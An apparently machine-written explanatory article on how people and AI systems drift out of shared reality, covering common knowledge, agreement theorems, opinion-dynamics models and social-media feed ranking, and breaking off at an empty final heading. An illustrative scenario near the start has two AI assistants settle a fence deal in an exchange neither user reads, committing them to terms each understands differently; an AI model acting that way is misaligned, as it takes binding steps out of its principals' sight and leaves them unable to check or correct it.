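# Desynchronisation between people and AI systems, and whether a shared reality can be maintained

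## What shared reality is and the ways it can come apart

People who live or work together share a great deal, mostly without noticing. They have seen much of the same evidence, use words in roughly the same way, and have similar ideas of what it takes to prove something. They also expect all this of each other, which is why a stranger can ask for directions and a jury can reach a verdict. Desynchronisation is a growing and lasting gap in these respects between people, AI systems, or groups of either. The term is loose and there is no settled theory of it. The evidence is scattered across the philosophy of language, game theory, social psychology, computer science and, more recently, psychiatry.

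Suppose a water pipe bursts under a street, floods two adjoining gardens and brings down the fence between them. Marta asks her AI assistant what happened. It finds the water company's notice and answers that an old pipe failed. Owen, next door, asks another company's assistant, which keeps a record of his long-standing distrust of utilities. It finds a residents' forum and answers that a contractor's digger hit the pipe. Both neighbours then let their assistants settle who pays for the fence. After a short exchange that neither neighbour reads, the assistants report a deal in which the neighbours will split the "reasonable cost". Marta's assistant has taken this to mean the cheapest of three quotes, while Owen's has taken it to mean the price of an identical fence.

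This example has gaps at three layers. Marta and Owen have different beliefs about what happened in their own street, which is a gap between people. Owen does not know that his stored profile shaped the answer he got, and Marta does not know what her assistant has committed her to; these are gaps between a person and an AI. The two assistants attach different meanings to the same phrase, perhaps because each comes from a family of systems with its own habits, which is a gap between AI ecosystems. The neighbours could easily settle the fence issue by talking, but they don't know there is anything to settle.

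### The systems involved

A large language model (here, a "model") is a computer system that learns from a very large amount of text and can answer questions and carry out tasks. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), describes two stages of training. In the first, the model stores a vast amount of information about the world in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In the second, developers refine its behaviour, including by preference tuning, in which people judge which of several answers is best and developers train the model to produce more answers of that kind. A model's answers on contested matters therefore depend partly on whose judgments its developers collected.

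An AI agent is a model set up to act over many steps, with tools and memory. It can browse the web, send messages and make arrangements for its user with little supervision. An AI ecosystem is a set of models, agents and users that mostly interact with and learn from each other. Owen's assistant might belong to one that includes the company's other customers, the forums where their agents post, and the next model the company trains on those forums.

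That last link closes a loop that already exists. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote some or all of about 9% of published US news articles. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, recount how academics invented an eye disease in 2024 and described it in two obviously bogus papers; models later presented the disease as real to people who asked for medical information. Marchal and colleagues fear that badly aligned agents could produce a wider "epistemic drift" of this sort. Their paper anticipates risks from capabilities that developers are building, and does not measure how much drift has occurred.

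### Shared reality, common ground, common knowledge and convention

Four ideas from older research describe what the neighbours could lose. The ideas overlap, and writers often use them interchangeably, but they differ in important ways.

*Shared reality* is a term from social psychology. Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021), in *Shared Reality*, define it as the perceived commonality of inner states, such as feelings and beliefs. An earlier and longer paper by Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009), *Shared Reality*, draws on a 1996 review by Hardin and Higgins and sets four conditions. First, people must have an inner state in common, not just outward behaviour. A boy who mimics his sister's nodding as she listens to her favourite song does not share her pleasure in it. Second, the state must be about something. Third, people must come to share it from a suitable motive, chiefly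 the wish to understand the thing or to be close to one another. Fourth, they must experience their inner states as matching.

This last condition makes shared reality depend on perception, so a person can have it by mistake. Echterhoff and colleagues imagine a newcomer to a laboratory who finds the established members arrogant and thinks a second newcomer's stiffness at a meeting shows that she agrees. The first newcomer has a shared reality until the second explains that these people are her academic idols and she is just nervous. A group's shared reality consists of what its members believe and each member's sense that the others believe it too. It can hold the group together even if the beliefs are false, and it can fail among people who agree if they stop believing that they do.

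Experiments on what psychologists call the saying-is-believing effect show how feeling that one shares a view with someone affects memory. Participants read about a man whose behaviour could pass for either "independent" or "aloof", then describe him to someone else. The experimenters mention in passing that the recipient likes or dislikes the man, and most participants slant their description to suit. When asked minutes or weeks later to reproduce the original text as exactly as possible, participants recall it with the same slant. This bias appeared when participants learned that the recipient had recognised the man from their description, but not when they learned that the recipient had failed. It also disappeared when the experimenters paid participants to slant the description or bluntly instructed them to. So people come to believe what they have said only when they feel they have connected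 with the person they said it to. The recipients in these studies were presented as human, so the experiments cannot establish whether an agreeable chatbot has the same effect.

*Common ground* is a concept from the study of conversation. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, defines it as everything that the members of a group believe they have in common, including what they know, what they assume and what they can see around them. In his example, Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. For their plan to be common ground, each must expect to be there, believe that both expect it, and believe that both hold that belief. Some common ground is personal and comes from shared experiences. The rest is communal. For example, two paediatricians who have never met can assume a good deal about each other once they know each other's profession.

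People can put something in the common ground without believing it. In Stalnaker's (2002) *Common Ground*, Alice is at a party and refers to "the man drinking a martini", but Bob knows the glass holds Perrier. Bob may let it pass, since he can tell whom she means. Stalnaker therefore defines common ground as what everyone accepts for the purpose of the conversation, believes that everyone accepts, and so on. People can also have common ground without sharing a reality. Echterhoff and colleagues point out that a scientist and a politician can both know what an "IRB" is (a board that reviews the ethics of research), and so be able to talk about such boards, while one thinks them a nuisance and the other a safeguard.

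Clark doubts that chatbots can build much common ground with people, because they have no biography and belong to no communities. He writes that a nuclear physicist will wonder whether a chatbot can discuss quarks as a colleague would. His point about biography is weakening, since assistants increasingly remember past exchanges with their users, as Owen's does. His point about community holds up better. Models know physics, but they have no job title from which the physicist could infer what she can take for granted, as she can with a colleague.

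*Common knowledge* is a stricter notion. It requires that everyone knows something, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on indefinitely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who have each heard privately that their instructor will be late. They all know it, but each may think she is the only one who does. It becomes common knowledge once one student says it aloud. An old puzzle in the same entry shows how this difference can change what people do. Several diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and none can see their own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped. Suppose there are two messy diners, Ann and Ben. Each can see the other's face, so both already know what the cook has announced. Neither wipes at the first ring. Ann then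 reasons that if her face were clean, Ben would have seen no messy faces, realised that his own was messy, and wiped it. Since he didn't, her face must be messy too. Ben reasons the same way, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. With *k* messy diners, they all wipe at the *k*th ring. This reasoning could not start without the cook's announcement, even though every diner already knew that at least one face was messy.

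No mind could check an endless ladder of beliefs about beliefs. Clark calculates that the first four rungs alone come to 30 propositions for two people and to more than 11,000 for ten. The philosopher David Lewis found a way round this, which is to look at the evidence instead of the ladder. Something becomes common ground through a *basis*, a state of affairs that meets three requirements:

1. each person has the information that the basis holds;
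2. the basis indicates to each person that everyone has this information;
3. the basis indicates to each person the thing in question.

A notice on a lamp post meets all three conditions when Marta and Owen read it side by side. An answer in a private chat meets at most the first and the last, even if their two assistants give identical answers, because nothing in Marta's chat shows her what Owen has read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) makes the same contrast with email. Betty can email Fred and Barney separately to say she will be in town, or she can tell both in one message, and only the joint message gives the two men common ground. People on a street where everyone has an accurate private assistant could therefore be better informed than people on a street with one noticeboard, and still be worse at acting together.

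A *convention* is one of several workable ways to coordinate, which people keep to because they expect others to keep to it. Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gives the example of a telephone call that cuts out. Both parties want to resume, and they will if exactly one of them rings back. It hardly matters which, so each has to guess what the other will do. For larger groups, the standard example is which side of the road to drive on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) notes that everybody eats and sleeps too, but these are not conventions, because no alternative would serve as well. The entry also breaks Lewis's analysis into conditions: everyone follows the regularity and believes that the others do; this belief gives each a reason to follow it; people prefer general conformity to conformity with a few exceptions; a different regularity could have done the job; and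 all of this is mutually known.

That final condition is disputed. *Common Knowledge and Convention* (2008) reports that evolutionary analyses of certain classes of games do not require common knowledge. If agents can follow a convention without knowing anything about each other's knowledge, simple learning from success and failure may be enough to produce one. Two groups of agents could then settle into different habits that no human or machine chose. When two groups follow different conventions, unlike when they hold conflicting beliefs, neither has to be wrong. British and French drivers keep to different sides of the road without disagreeing about any fact, but the difference causes trouble when they cross from one country to the other.

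### Four kinds of gap

People and AI systems can come to differ in the evidence they have seen, the beliefs they hold, the words and conventions they use, or the standards of proof they apply. In practice, several of these differences can occur together, but each needs its own measurement, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Evidence is the easiest to compare. A researcher can log the news items, search results or retrieved documents that each party saw and count the overlap. To compare beliefs, a researcher can ask everyone the same question, preferably for a probability, and measure how far apart the answers are. It is also useful to ask people to guess each other's answers, since shared reality depends on those guesses too and surveys that record only opinions miss them.

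Conventions need a different approach, because people asked what a word means tend to give a dictionary definition that everyone agrees on. It is better to give people a task in pairs, first with members of their own group and then with members of another, and compare how often they coordinate. Marta's and Owen's assistants would both have defined "reasonable cost" in much the same way, but they would have picked different quotes if asked to choose an acceptable one from a list.

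Differences in standards of proof are the hardest to see because they can look the same as differences in evidence. Under the usual rule for revising beliefs, a person multiplies their earlier odds on a claim by how much likelier the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose both neighbours begin at even odds that the pipe failed from age. Marta thinks the company's notice is four times as likely if the claim is true, so reading it moves her to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Owen thinks the company would have published the same notice in either case, so he multiplies by 1 and stays at 50%. He would also be at 50% if he shared Marta's standards but had never seen the notice. A survey of beliefs would give the same result in both cases, even though showing him the notice would change his mind only in the second. To detect a gap in standards, a researcher has to give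 both people the same evidence and record how far each one's belief moves.

Pollak and colleagues, two of them specialists in psychosis, think the gap that deserves the most attention is a loss of agreement on which sources have authority and what counts as evidence. They suggest that a chatbot's warmth, persona and memory may lead a user to give more weight to what it says, whatever particular beliefs it encourages. They offer this as a hypothesis, supporting their argument with clinical cases rather than data on the general public. They also cite the World Health Organization's definition of a delusion, which relies on common standards because it depends partly on whether other people share the belief and whether the surrounding culture accepts it. Polls now find that about 10% of adults think AI is already conscious, so a clinician whose patient believes this can no longer learn much by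 asking what the culture accepts.

Identifying any of the four takes at least two measurements some time apart. People have always differed, and a gap counts as desynchronisation only if it grows and lasts.

### How this differs from ordinary disagreement

If Marta blames the old pipe and Owen blames the digger, but both would accept the verdict of an engineer who dug up the pipe, they have an ordinary disagreement, even if it is heated. They can still state what they disagree about, and they know what would settle it. They would not be better off if all such differences disappeared. Echterhoff and colleagues cite research in which groups reached wrong decisions because they dwelt on information all members already had and neglected what only some of them knew.

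The neighbours are worse off if Owen thinks the engineer is in the company's pay and can name nobody whose finding he would accept, because they can then state their difference but have no way to resolve it. In the fence case, looking at the two quotes would settle the matter at once, but nobody knows there is anything to settle. Stalnaker calls a conversation defective when the parties take different things for granted, and he observes that they may all believe nothing is wrong. When they do, nothing prompts them to correct the difference.

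Face to face, people catch many such faults as they talk. Clark reproduces an exchange in which Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. She is unsure of the phrase, so she repeats it back to him and answers once he confirms it. Clark calls this constant checking grounding. It never gives certainty, but it makes understanding good enough for the purpose at hand. Grounding needs communication in both directions. A newsreader, for example, cannot see puzzled faces and has to guess what the audience already knows. Marta and Owen have put themselves in a stranger position, because any checking over "reasonable cost" took place between two systems, where neither of them could observe it.

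People can repair a shared reality without coming to agree. Pollak and colleagues would count it a hopeful outcome if people had only a shared framework for mapping their disagreements about evidence, agency and meaning. The opposite extreme is what they call atomisation, in which each person and their AI systems keep their own criteria for truth, and two neighbours could no longer work out even where they disagree.

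## When separate parties converge and when they stay apart

Mathematicians and economists have worked out in some detail what it takes for two parties to reach agreement. Most of their results concern idealised reasoners, but they are still useful because each rests on conditions that can fail for real people and machines.

### Agreement between ideal reasoners

The best-known result is from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976). Two people start with a common prior, meaning that they give the same probability to every way the world might be before seeing any evidence. Each then sees different evidence and forms a new probability, or posterior, for some claim. Aumann proved that if the two posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal, even if neither person reveals any evidence.

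*Agreeing to Disagree* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997), a survey of the work that followed, retells a detective story to illustrate the reasoning. Alice and Bob trained at the same police school and would draw the same conclusion from the same clues. They investigate a murder separately, then discuss whom they plan to arrest, but not their clues, until both plans are common knowledge. Suppose Alice plans to arrest the butler. Then every set of clues she might hold, given what is now public between them, points to the butler. The school taught them that if a blood test would lead them to the butler whatever its result, they should arrest him without running it. By that rule, the public facts alone are reason enough to arrest the butler. If Bob planned to arrest the cook, the same facts would be reason enough to arrest the cook, but the rule cannot give both answers. So they arrest the same person.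 The proof for probabilities has the same structure but uses an average instead of the school's rule.

Parties who follow the same rules do not always converge, though. Bonanno and Nehring report a counterexample by Moses and Nachum with three suspects, A, B and C. An officer who has ruled out exactly one suspect must arrest whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, and an officer who has ruled out nobody must arrest nobody. Columbo has ruled out C, so he plans to arrest A. Maigret has no clues and plans no arrest. They tell each other their plans, but neither learns anything that changes his own, so they continue to differ, and both know it.

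People rarely start out with common knowledge of each other's posteriors, but they can reach it by talking. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two people with a common prior and finitely many possible observations will reach the same posterior if they keep announcing their current probabilities and updating on what they hear. Bonanno and Nehring give an example with two scientists, here called Iris and Jon. Exactly one of seven candidate laws of nature holds, and the scientists want to know whether a claim is true.

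| Law | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability, in 32nds | 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Is the claim true under this law? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The claim starts at 24/32, or 75%. Iris will learn from her experiment whether the true law is one of laws 1 to 3, one of laws 4 to 6, or law 7. Jon will learn from his whether it is one of laws 1, 2 and 4 or one of laws 3, 5, 6 and 7. The true law is law 6, so the claim is false.

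1. Iris learns that the law is 4, 5 or 6, and puts the claim at 12/14, or 86%. Jon learns that it is 3, 5, 6 or 7, and puts the claim at 15/21, or 71%. They exchange these numbers.
2. Jon sees that under law 7 Iris would have said 0%. He drops law 7 and moves to 15/17, or 88%. Iris sees that under law 4 Jon would have said 9/11, or 82%. She drops law 4 and moves to 7/9, or 78%. They exchange numbers again.
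3. Jon sees that under law 3 Iris would by now be certain of the claim. He drops law 3 and arrives at 78% too.

They now agree, and both are further from the truth than when they started. Agreement can also leave evidence unused. Suppose two coins are tossed, Iris sees one and Jon sees the other, and the claim is that the coins match. Each says 50%, and neither learns anything from the other's number, so they agree on 50% even though their combined evidence would settle the claim. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare in their model and that talkers usually reach, in one step, the value they would have reached by pooling their evidence. But they also constructed conversations of any length in which both parties repeat the same conflicting numbers until the final step, when they agree.

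With three or more people, it matters who hears what. Bonanno and Nehring cite work by Parikh and Krasucki on groups whose members tell each other their opinions in private messages. Such a group may never agree, even if its members follow a reasonable order for who speaks to whom.

### Objections to the common prior

People often knowingly disagree, so at least one of Aumann's premises must often fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two possible explanations. One is that the parties lack common knowledge of each other's opinions and of how each forms them. Each needs to know both the other's probability and that the other updates correctly, since otherwise each can blame the difference on the other's bad reasoning. This explains some disagreements, but it seems contrived as an explanation of all of them.

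The other way to avoid the conclusion is to reject the assumption that people share a common prior. Defenders of the assumption argue that rational people can differ only because they have different information. Critics reply that this restates the assumption, which economists call the Harsanyi doctrine, without giving a reason to believe it.

A common prior requires more than the same starting odds on one question. Marta and Owen both began at even odds that the pipe failed from age, but a prior in Aumann's sense also covers how likely the water company is to publish its notice in each case, and they disagree about that. They could tell each other their probabilities, and understand each other perfectly, without moving any closer. The last section called this a gap in standards of proof. In this framework it is a gap in priors, and Aumann's theorem gives no reason to expect that talking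 will close it.

It is also hard to tell from outside which premise has failed. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) argue in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite conversation, "no matter how crazy it sounds", is rational in some context. So if two people or two AI agents keep repeating conflicting numbers, the transcript alone is not enough to tell whether they are on the way to agreement or have no common prior.

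### When messages may not arrive

Iris and Jon could count on their messages getting through. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, studied what happens when messages might not arrive, starting from an older puzzle called the coordinated attack. Two generals are camped on hills either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, who might get lost or be captured. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn." He won't attack unless he knows the message arrived, so General B sends the messenger back to confirm. B knows A is waiting for this, so he won't attack unless he knows the confirmation arrived, and A has to confirm that too. Each delivery adds another level to what the generals know about each other's knowledge, but no number of deliveries can supply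 every level.

A short proof shows that the generals can never be sure of attacking together. If no messages are delivered, B doesn't know that A wants to attack, so zero messages are too few. Now suppose that *k* messages are too few but *k* + 1 are enough. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack whether or not it arrives. But then *k* messages were enough after all, which is a contradiction. No number of messages is enough, so the generals stay in their camps even if every message gets through.

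Even guaranteed delivery does not ensure common knowledge if the timing is uncertain. Halpern and Moses imagine two machines, R2 and D2, whose messages arrive either at once or after a fixed delay of, say, one second. R2 sends a message and must wait a second to be sure that D2 has it. D2 cannot tell whether the message was delayed, so R2 must wait another second to be sure that D2 knows R2 is sure. Each further round of this reasoning takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds. A shared clock and a timestamp on the message would solve the problem, because both machines could then tell when the delay must be over. Halpern and Moses conclude that without perfect synchrony, no practical system can gain common knowledge of anything new, and neither can a roomful of people listening to an announcement.

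Yet people and computers coordinate every day, partly because few tasks need perfectly simultaneous action. If a broadcast reaches everyone within a few seconds, they have what Halpern and Moses call ε-common knowledge, where ε is the length of that interval. This is enough for actions that may happen a few seconds apart. The drawback is that information can differ from place to place in the meantime. For example, copies of a database kept in several places can hold conflicting records until a change has reached them all.

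*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) goes further and changes the definition of common knowledge. It ties each person's knowledge to an event instead of a moment, so general A knows *as she sends* the message that general B will know *as he receives it* that A knew as she sent it, and so on. Suppose conditions become clear at noon, the generals want to attack at sundown, and each needs an hour to prepare. The messenger takes between one and two hours but always arrives. The generals would not have common knowledge before sundown under the old definition, but they have it in good time under the new one, so A can reasonably start preparing when she sends the message and B when he receives it. The new definition helps with uncertain timing but not with lost messages.

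Halpern and Moses point out that when a channel loses messages, no protocol can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other will eventually follow, but that a protocol can make this highly likely. The corresponding state of mind is common *p*-belief, in which everyone assigns a proposition a probability of at least *p*, everyone assigns a probability of at least *p* to everyone's doing so, and so on.

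Many levels of knowing what the other person knows are a poor substitute for common knowledge, at least in theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in which two friends want to meet at whichever of two restaurant branches their favourite chef is working in. Only one of them learns which branch it is, and going to the second branch alone is a bad outcome. If the chef is at the second branch, she emails her friend, and their computers automatically confirm each email and each confirmation, with a small chance of failure every time. Rubinstein proved that however many confirmations arrive, two perfectly rational friends will still go to the first branch, which is safer. He also thought that real people would not behave like this. The philosopher Harvey Lederman attributes the result to the assumption that the players have common knowledge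 of their own rationality. If each thinks the other might simply go to the second branch, a few messages are enough for both to go there.

Who is in touch with whom also matters. The encyclopedia describes a model by Michael Chwe in which four people will each join a revolt only if at least three take part. If they are arranged in a ring and each knows only how willing their two neighbours are, everyone knows of three willing people, counting themselves. Nobody joins, though, because nobody can tell whether their neighbours also know of three. If three of them all know how willing the others in that group are, those three revolt. Acquaintances spread news across a society faster than close friends do, but small groups in which everybody talks to everybody build common knowledge more readily.

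Marta's and Owen's assistants do well by these standards, because software can exchange timestamped messages and resend any that go missing, but the neighbours themselves were not on the channel.

### People who average what they hear

In October 2004, 47% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats in a US poll believed Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. Sixteen months later the figures were 41% and 7%. Golub and Jackson (2011), in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, cite these polls and doubt that models of fully rational learners fit such cases, because the calculations are extremely complex and the models tend to predict quick consensus. They use a cruder rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced in 1974. In each round, everyone adopts a weighted average of the current opinions of the people they listen to, possibly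 including themselves, and the weights never change. If *p*(*t*) is the list of opinions in round *t* and *T* is the table of weights, with each row adding up to 1, then *p*(*t*) = *T p*(*t* − 1).

Suppose everyone in a network listens to everyone else, directly or through other people. Golub and Jackson (2007) explain in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that opinions then reach a consensus from any starting point if and only if the network is aperiodic, meaning that the lengths of its closed loops of listening have no common divisor above 1. Two people who each adopt the other's view every round fail this test and swap opinions for ever, but they would reach a consensus if one of them also gave some weight to their own view. Consensus forms because somebody with the lowest opinion listens to somebody with a higher one, and somebody with the highest listens to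 somebody with a lower one, so the extremes move closer together.

The consensus is an average of people's starting opinions, weighted by each person's influence, and its accuracy does not depend on how quickly they reach it. If the starting opinions are independent and right on average, the consensus approaches the truth as the society grows only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks towards zero. A small group to which everyone pays some attention, directly or through others, is enough to prevent this, because its mistakes continue to affect the consensus however large the society becomes.

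Homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves, slows agreement. Golub and Jackson found that the time to consensus rises ever more steeply with homophily but hardly depends on how many contacts people have, once they have more than a few. Doubling everyone's contacts in the same proportions leaves that time unchanged, because each person still hears the same mix of views. When a single contact is enough to pass on news, how fast it spreads depends on the number of contacts and not on homophily. Two groups can therefore hear the same rumour almost at once and still take very long to agree on how to interpret it.

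A little discussion can even be worse than none. In one of Golub and Jackson's cases, most people in a society start with correct information, but the larger of its two groups holds a disproportionate share of the misleading information. An immediate vote would produce the right answer. After some discussion, the larger group settles on the wrong answer and outvotes the smaller one, and only much more discussion between the groups corrects this.

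In DeGroot's model, people never stop listening to anyone. *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) analysed a version in which each person averages only the opinions within a certain distance of their own. Suppose six people hold opinions of 0, 10, 20, 35, 45 and 55 on a scale of 100, and ignore any view more than 15 points from their own. At first everyone listens to their nearest neighbours on the scale, so all six are connected at least indirectly. But the people at 20 and 35 come to listen to more people on their own side than on the other. After three rounds they are at about 19 and 36, too far apart to listen to each other, and the six settle permanently into two groups at about 15 and 40. If they listened to views up to 25 points away, all six would be at 27.5 after three rounds.

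### Two groups with their own sources

In the models above, people receive evidence at the start and then only talk. Real groups keep receiving new input while they talk, and much of it may never reach the other group. A small extension of DeGroot's rule illustrates this with invented numbers.

Let the two sides of Marta's street hold average opinions *x* and *y*. In each round, each side gives a share *s* of its attention to a private source, such as its usual feed or assistant. One source always reports *a* and the other always reports *b*. Of the attention that remains, each side gives a share *e* to the people across the road and the rest to itself. So:

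*x*(new) = *sa* + (1 − *s*)[(1 − *e*)*x* + *ey*]

*y*(new) = *sb* + (1 − *s*)[(1 − *e*)*y* + *ex*]

Subtracting one line from the other gives the gap *D* = *x* − *y* from round to round:

*D*(new) = *s*(*a* − *b*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − 2*e*)*D*

The private sources add to the gap in every round and contact shrinks it. It stops changing when the two effects balance, at

*D* = *s*(*a* − *b*) / (1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − 2*e*)).

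The table gives this lasting gap as a share of the difference between the sources.

| Attention to private source (*s*) | *e* = 0.01 | *e* = 0.05 | *e* = 0.1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% | 53% | 36% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 93% | 71% | 56% | 20% |

Suppose one side's source puts the chance that a digger hit the pipe at 80% and the other's puts it at 20%. If each side gives a tenth of its attention to its own source and *e* is 0.01, the two sides end up 51 percentage points apart. Raising *e* to 0.1 reduces the gap to 21 points. Even at *e* = 0.5, when people listen to the other side as much as to their own, the gap is still 6 points.

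Without private sources (*s* = 0), the gap always closes eventually, but slowly. At *e* = 0.01 it shrinks by 2% a round and takes about 34 rounds to halve. Separation is much quicker. If two sides start in full agreement and then turn to separate sources, with *s* = 0.1 and *e* still 0.01, the gap between them reaches 45% of the difference between the sources after six rounds.

Contact therefore has to increase when separate input does. If people double the attention they give to private sources, from 0.1 to 0.2, they have to raise *e* from 0.1 to about 0.23 to keep the gap the same. Neighbours who talk as much as they always did can still drift apart if each now hears more from a source of their own.

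The model represents distance but not truth. If *a* is correct and *b* is wrong, contact at *e* = 0.1 pulls the well-informed side almost a third of the way towards the error. A smaller gap is therefore not always better, and groups that keep some distance may also explore more possibilities. The model also leaves out trust, since *e* never changes. If people stopped listening to views too far from their own, as in Hegselmann and Krause's model, a gap of 51 points might push *e* to zero, and the two sides would then drift all the way to their sources. Averaging also doesn't suit conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on or which word to use in a naming game, because each agent has to pick one option.

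The other large omission from the model is strategy, since everyone in it reports their opinion honestly. A contractor who wants to avoid the bill for the pipe, or an assistant bargaining over a fence, may gain by misstating their beliefs, and listeners would then have to work out how much to discount what they hear.

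## How ranking algorithms give people different evidence

In the last section's model, each side of Marta's street kept hearing from a private source. For many people, a social media feed is one such source. A platform carries far more posts than anyone could read, so software chooses which ones each user sees and in what order. The software only selects from posts that other people could also find, whereas a chatbot can write each user a different answer. Even so, selection alone can leave two neighbours with very different evidence.

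### Inside a feed

X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). X's documentation (2026) describes the May 2026 version, which works in roughly five steps.

1. **Candidates.** The system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. It also searches the whole platform for posts by strangers, by turning the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and looking for the closest matches.
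2. **Filtering.** It drops posts that are old or that the user has already seen, along with anything from blocked accounts or containing words the user has muted.
3. **Prediction.** A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, takes in what the user has liked, replied to and shared. For each post, it estimates the probability of 15 reactions, from liking it to reporting it.
4. **Ranking.** The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Likes and reposts raise a post's score, while blocks and reports lower it. After some adjustments, such as marking down repeated posts by one author, the highest scorers go into the feed.
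5. **Reaction.** Whatever the user does next becomes part of the history used for later predictions. Records of this kind are also what the transformer learns from when engineers retrain it.

Suppose the water company's notice and a rumour about the digger could both appear in Marta's and Owen's feeds. The table uses invented weights of 1 for a like, 5 for a repost and −20 for a block.

| Reader and post | Like | Repost | Block | Score |
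|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta, company notice | 6% | 1% | 0% | 0.11 |
| Marta, digger rumour | 2% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.03 |
| Owen, company notice | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| Owen, digger rumour | 6% | 4% | 0% | 0.26 |

If each feed has room for one post about the flood, Marta sees the notice and Owen sees the rumour. If Owen reposts it, similar posts will probably score higher for him tomorrow. The formula has no term for whether a post is true or what the reader's neighbours are reading.

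Users have some control over their feeds. An earlier version of Twitter's ranking formula gave a high weight to the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* concludes that people could improve their feeds by spending a little time giving such feedback, but notes that platforms change their weights often. Outsiders still cannot fully reconstruct why a given post appeared. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* questions whether releasing part of the code will resolve complaints of political favouritism, partly because the role of X's own AI model, Grok, remains unclear.

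### Three causes of different feeds

Marta's and Owen's feeds could differ because they follow different accounts, have clicked on and blocked different things, or because the algorithm ranks posts differently for each of them. A chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, helps separate these causes. Any difference between two people's chronological feeds comes from the accounts they follow, and ranking can then widen or narrow that difference.

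*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for American users in summer 2023. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. The table shows what share of the political posts were conservative.

| Participants | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
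|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Republicans and independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Gap | 47.0 points | 44.9 points |

The two groups saw very different political content before ranking. Ranking narrowed the gap slightly by showing both groups more conservative posts.

Ranking had a larger effect on the type of source. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds but only 11% in the algorithmic ones, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. The algorithm also favoured activists from the user's own side. So both groups saw less of the reporting they might have had in common and more from people arguing for a party. These figures don't measure how many posts any two users both saw; two Democrats, for example, could have equally liberal feeds with no posts in common.

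Facebook users also hear more from their own side than from the other, though few hear only from their own. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) analysed data on all active adult users in the United States in 2020. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those that leaned the other way. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news 6.7%.

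### Missing voices and distrusted voices

The activist Eli Pariser used the term "filter bubble" for the way personalisation technology narrows what people see. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, treats it as one kind of *epistemic bubble*, a network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from reliable professors of aesthetics. He would hear about every development in opera and ballet but could miss his country's slide into fascism. People in a bubble may also become overconfident, because they hear the same view many times and take each repetition as fresh support. Nguyen illustrates this with Wittgenstein's example of a reader who checks a headline by looking at more copies of the same newspaper.

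An *echo chamber* is a community whose members trust each other far more than they trust outsiders, and whose shared beliefs include reasons to distrust outsiders. Its members may still hear outsiders' views every day. Nguyen's examples include followers of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who attacked the mainstream media so consistently that his listeners had a ready reason to dismiss whatever it reported.

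Showing people what they have missed can burst a bubble, since they have no particular reason to reject it. In an echo chamber, the same evidence may have no effect or even backfire. Owen began at even odds on the old-pipe story, and the company's notice did not change his mind. Suppose members of his forum had warned him that the company would publish just such a notice to protect its contractor. He might then think the notice twice as likely if the story were false. Reading it would lower his belief in the story from 50% to 33%, and the forum would look well informed for having predicted it.

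Nguyen's real-life example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. One believer went there with a rifle, found no captive children and gave himself up to the police. Others on his forum decided he was a paid actor and took this as further proof of the conspiracy.

Nguyen also objects to studies of media habits that find most people see sources from across the political spectrum and conclude that echo chambers are a myth. Such data are evidence only against bubbles. The Facebook percentages above have the same limit, because a user may distrust everything in the quarter of their feed that comes from the other side.

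Ranking determines what people see, so its most direct effect is to create bubbles. It could also help build echo chambers if it favoured posts that discredit the other side.

### What happened when researchers changed the feed

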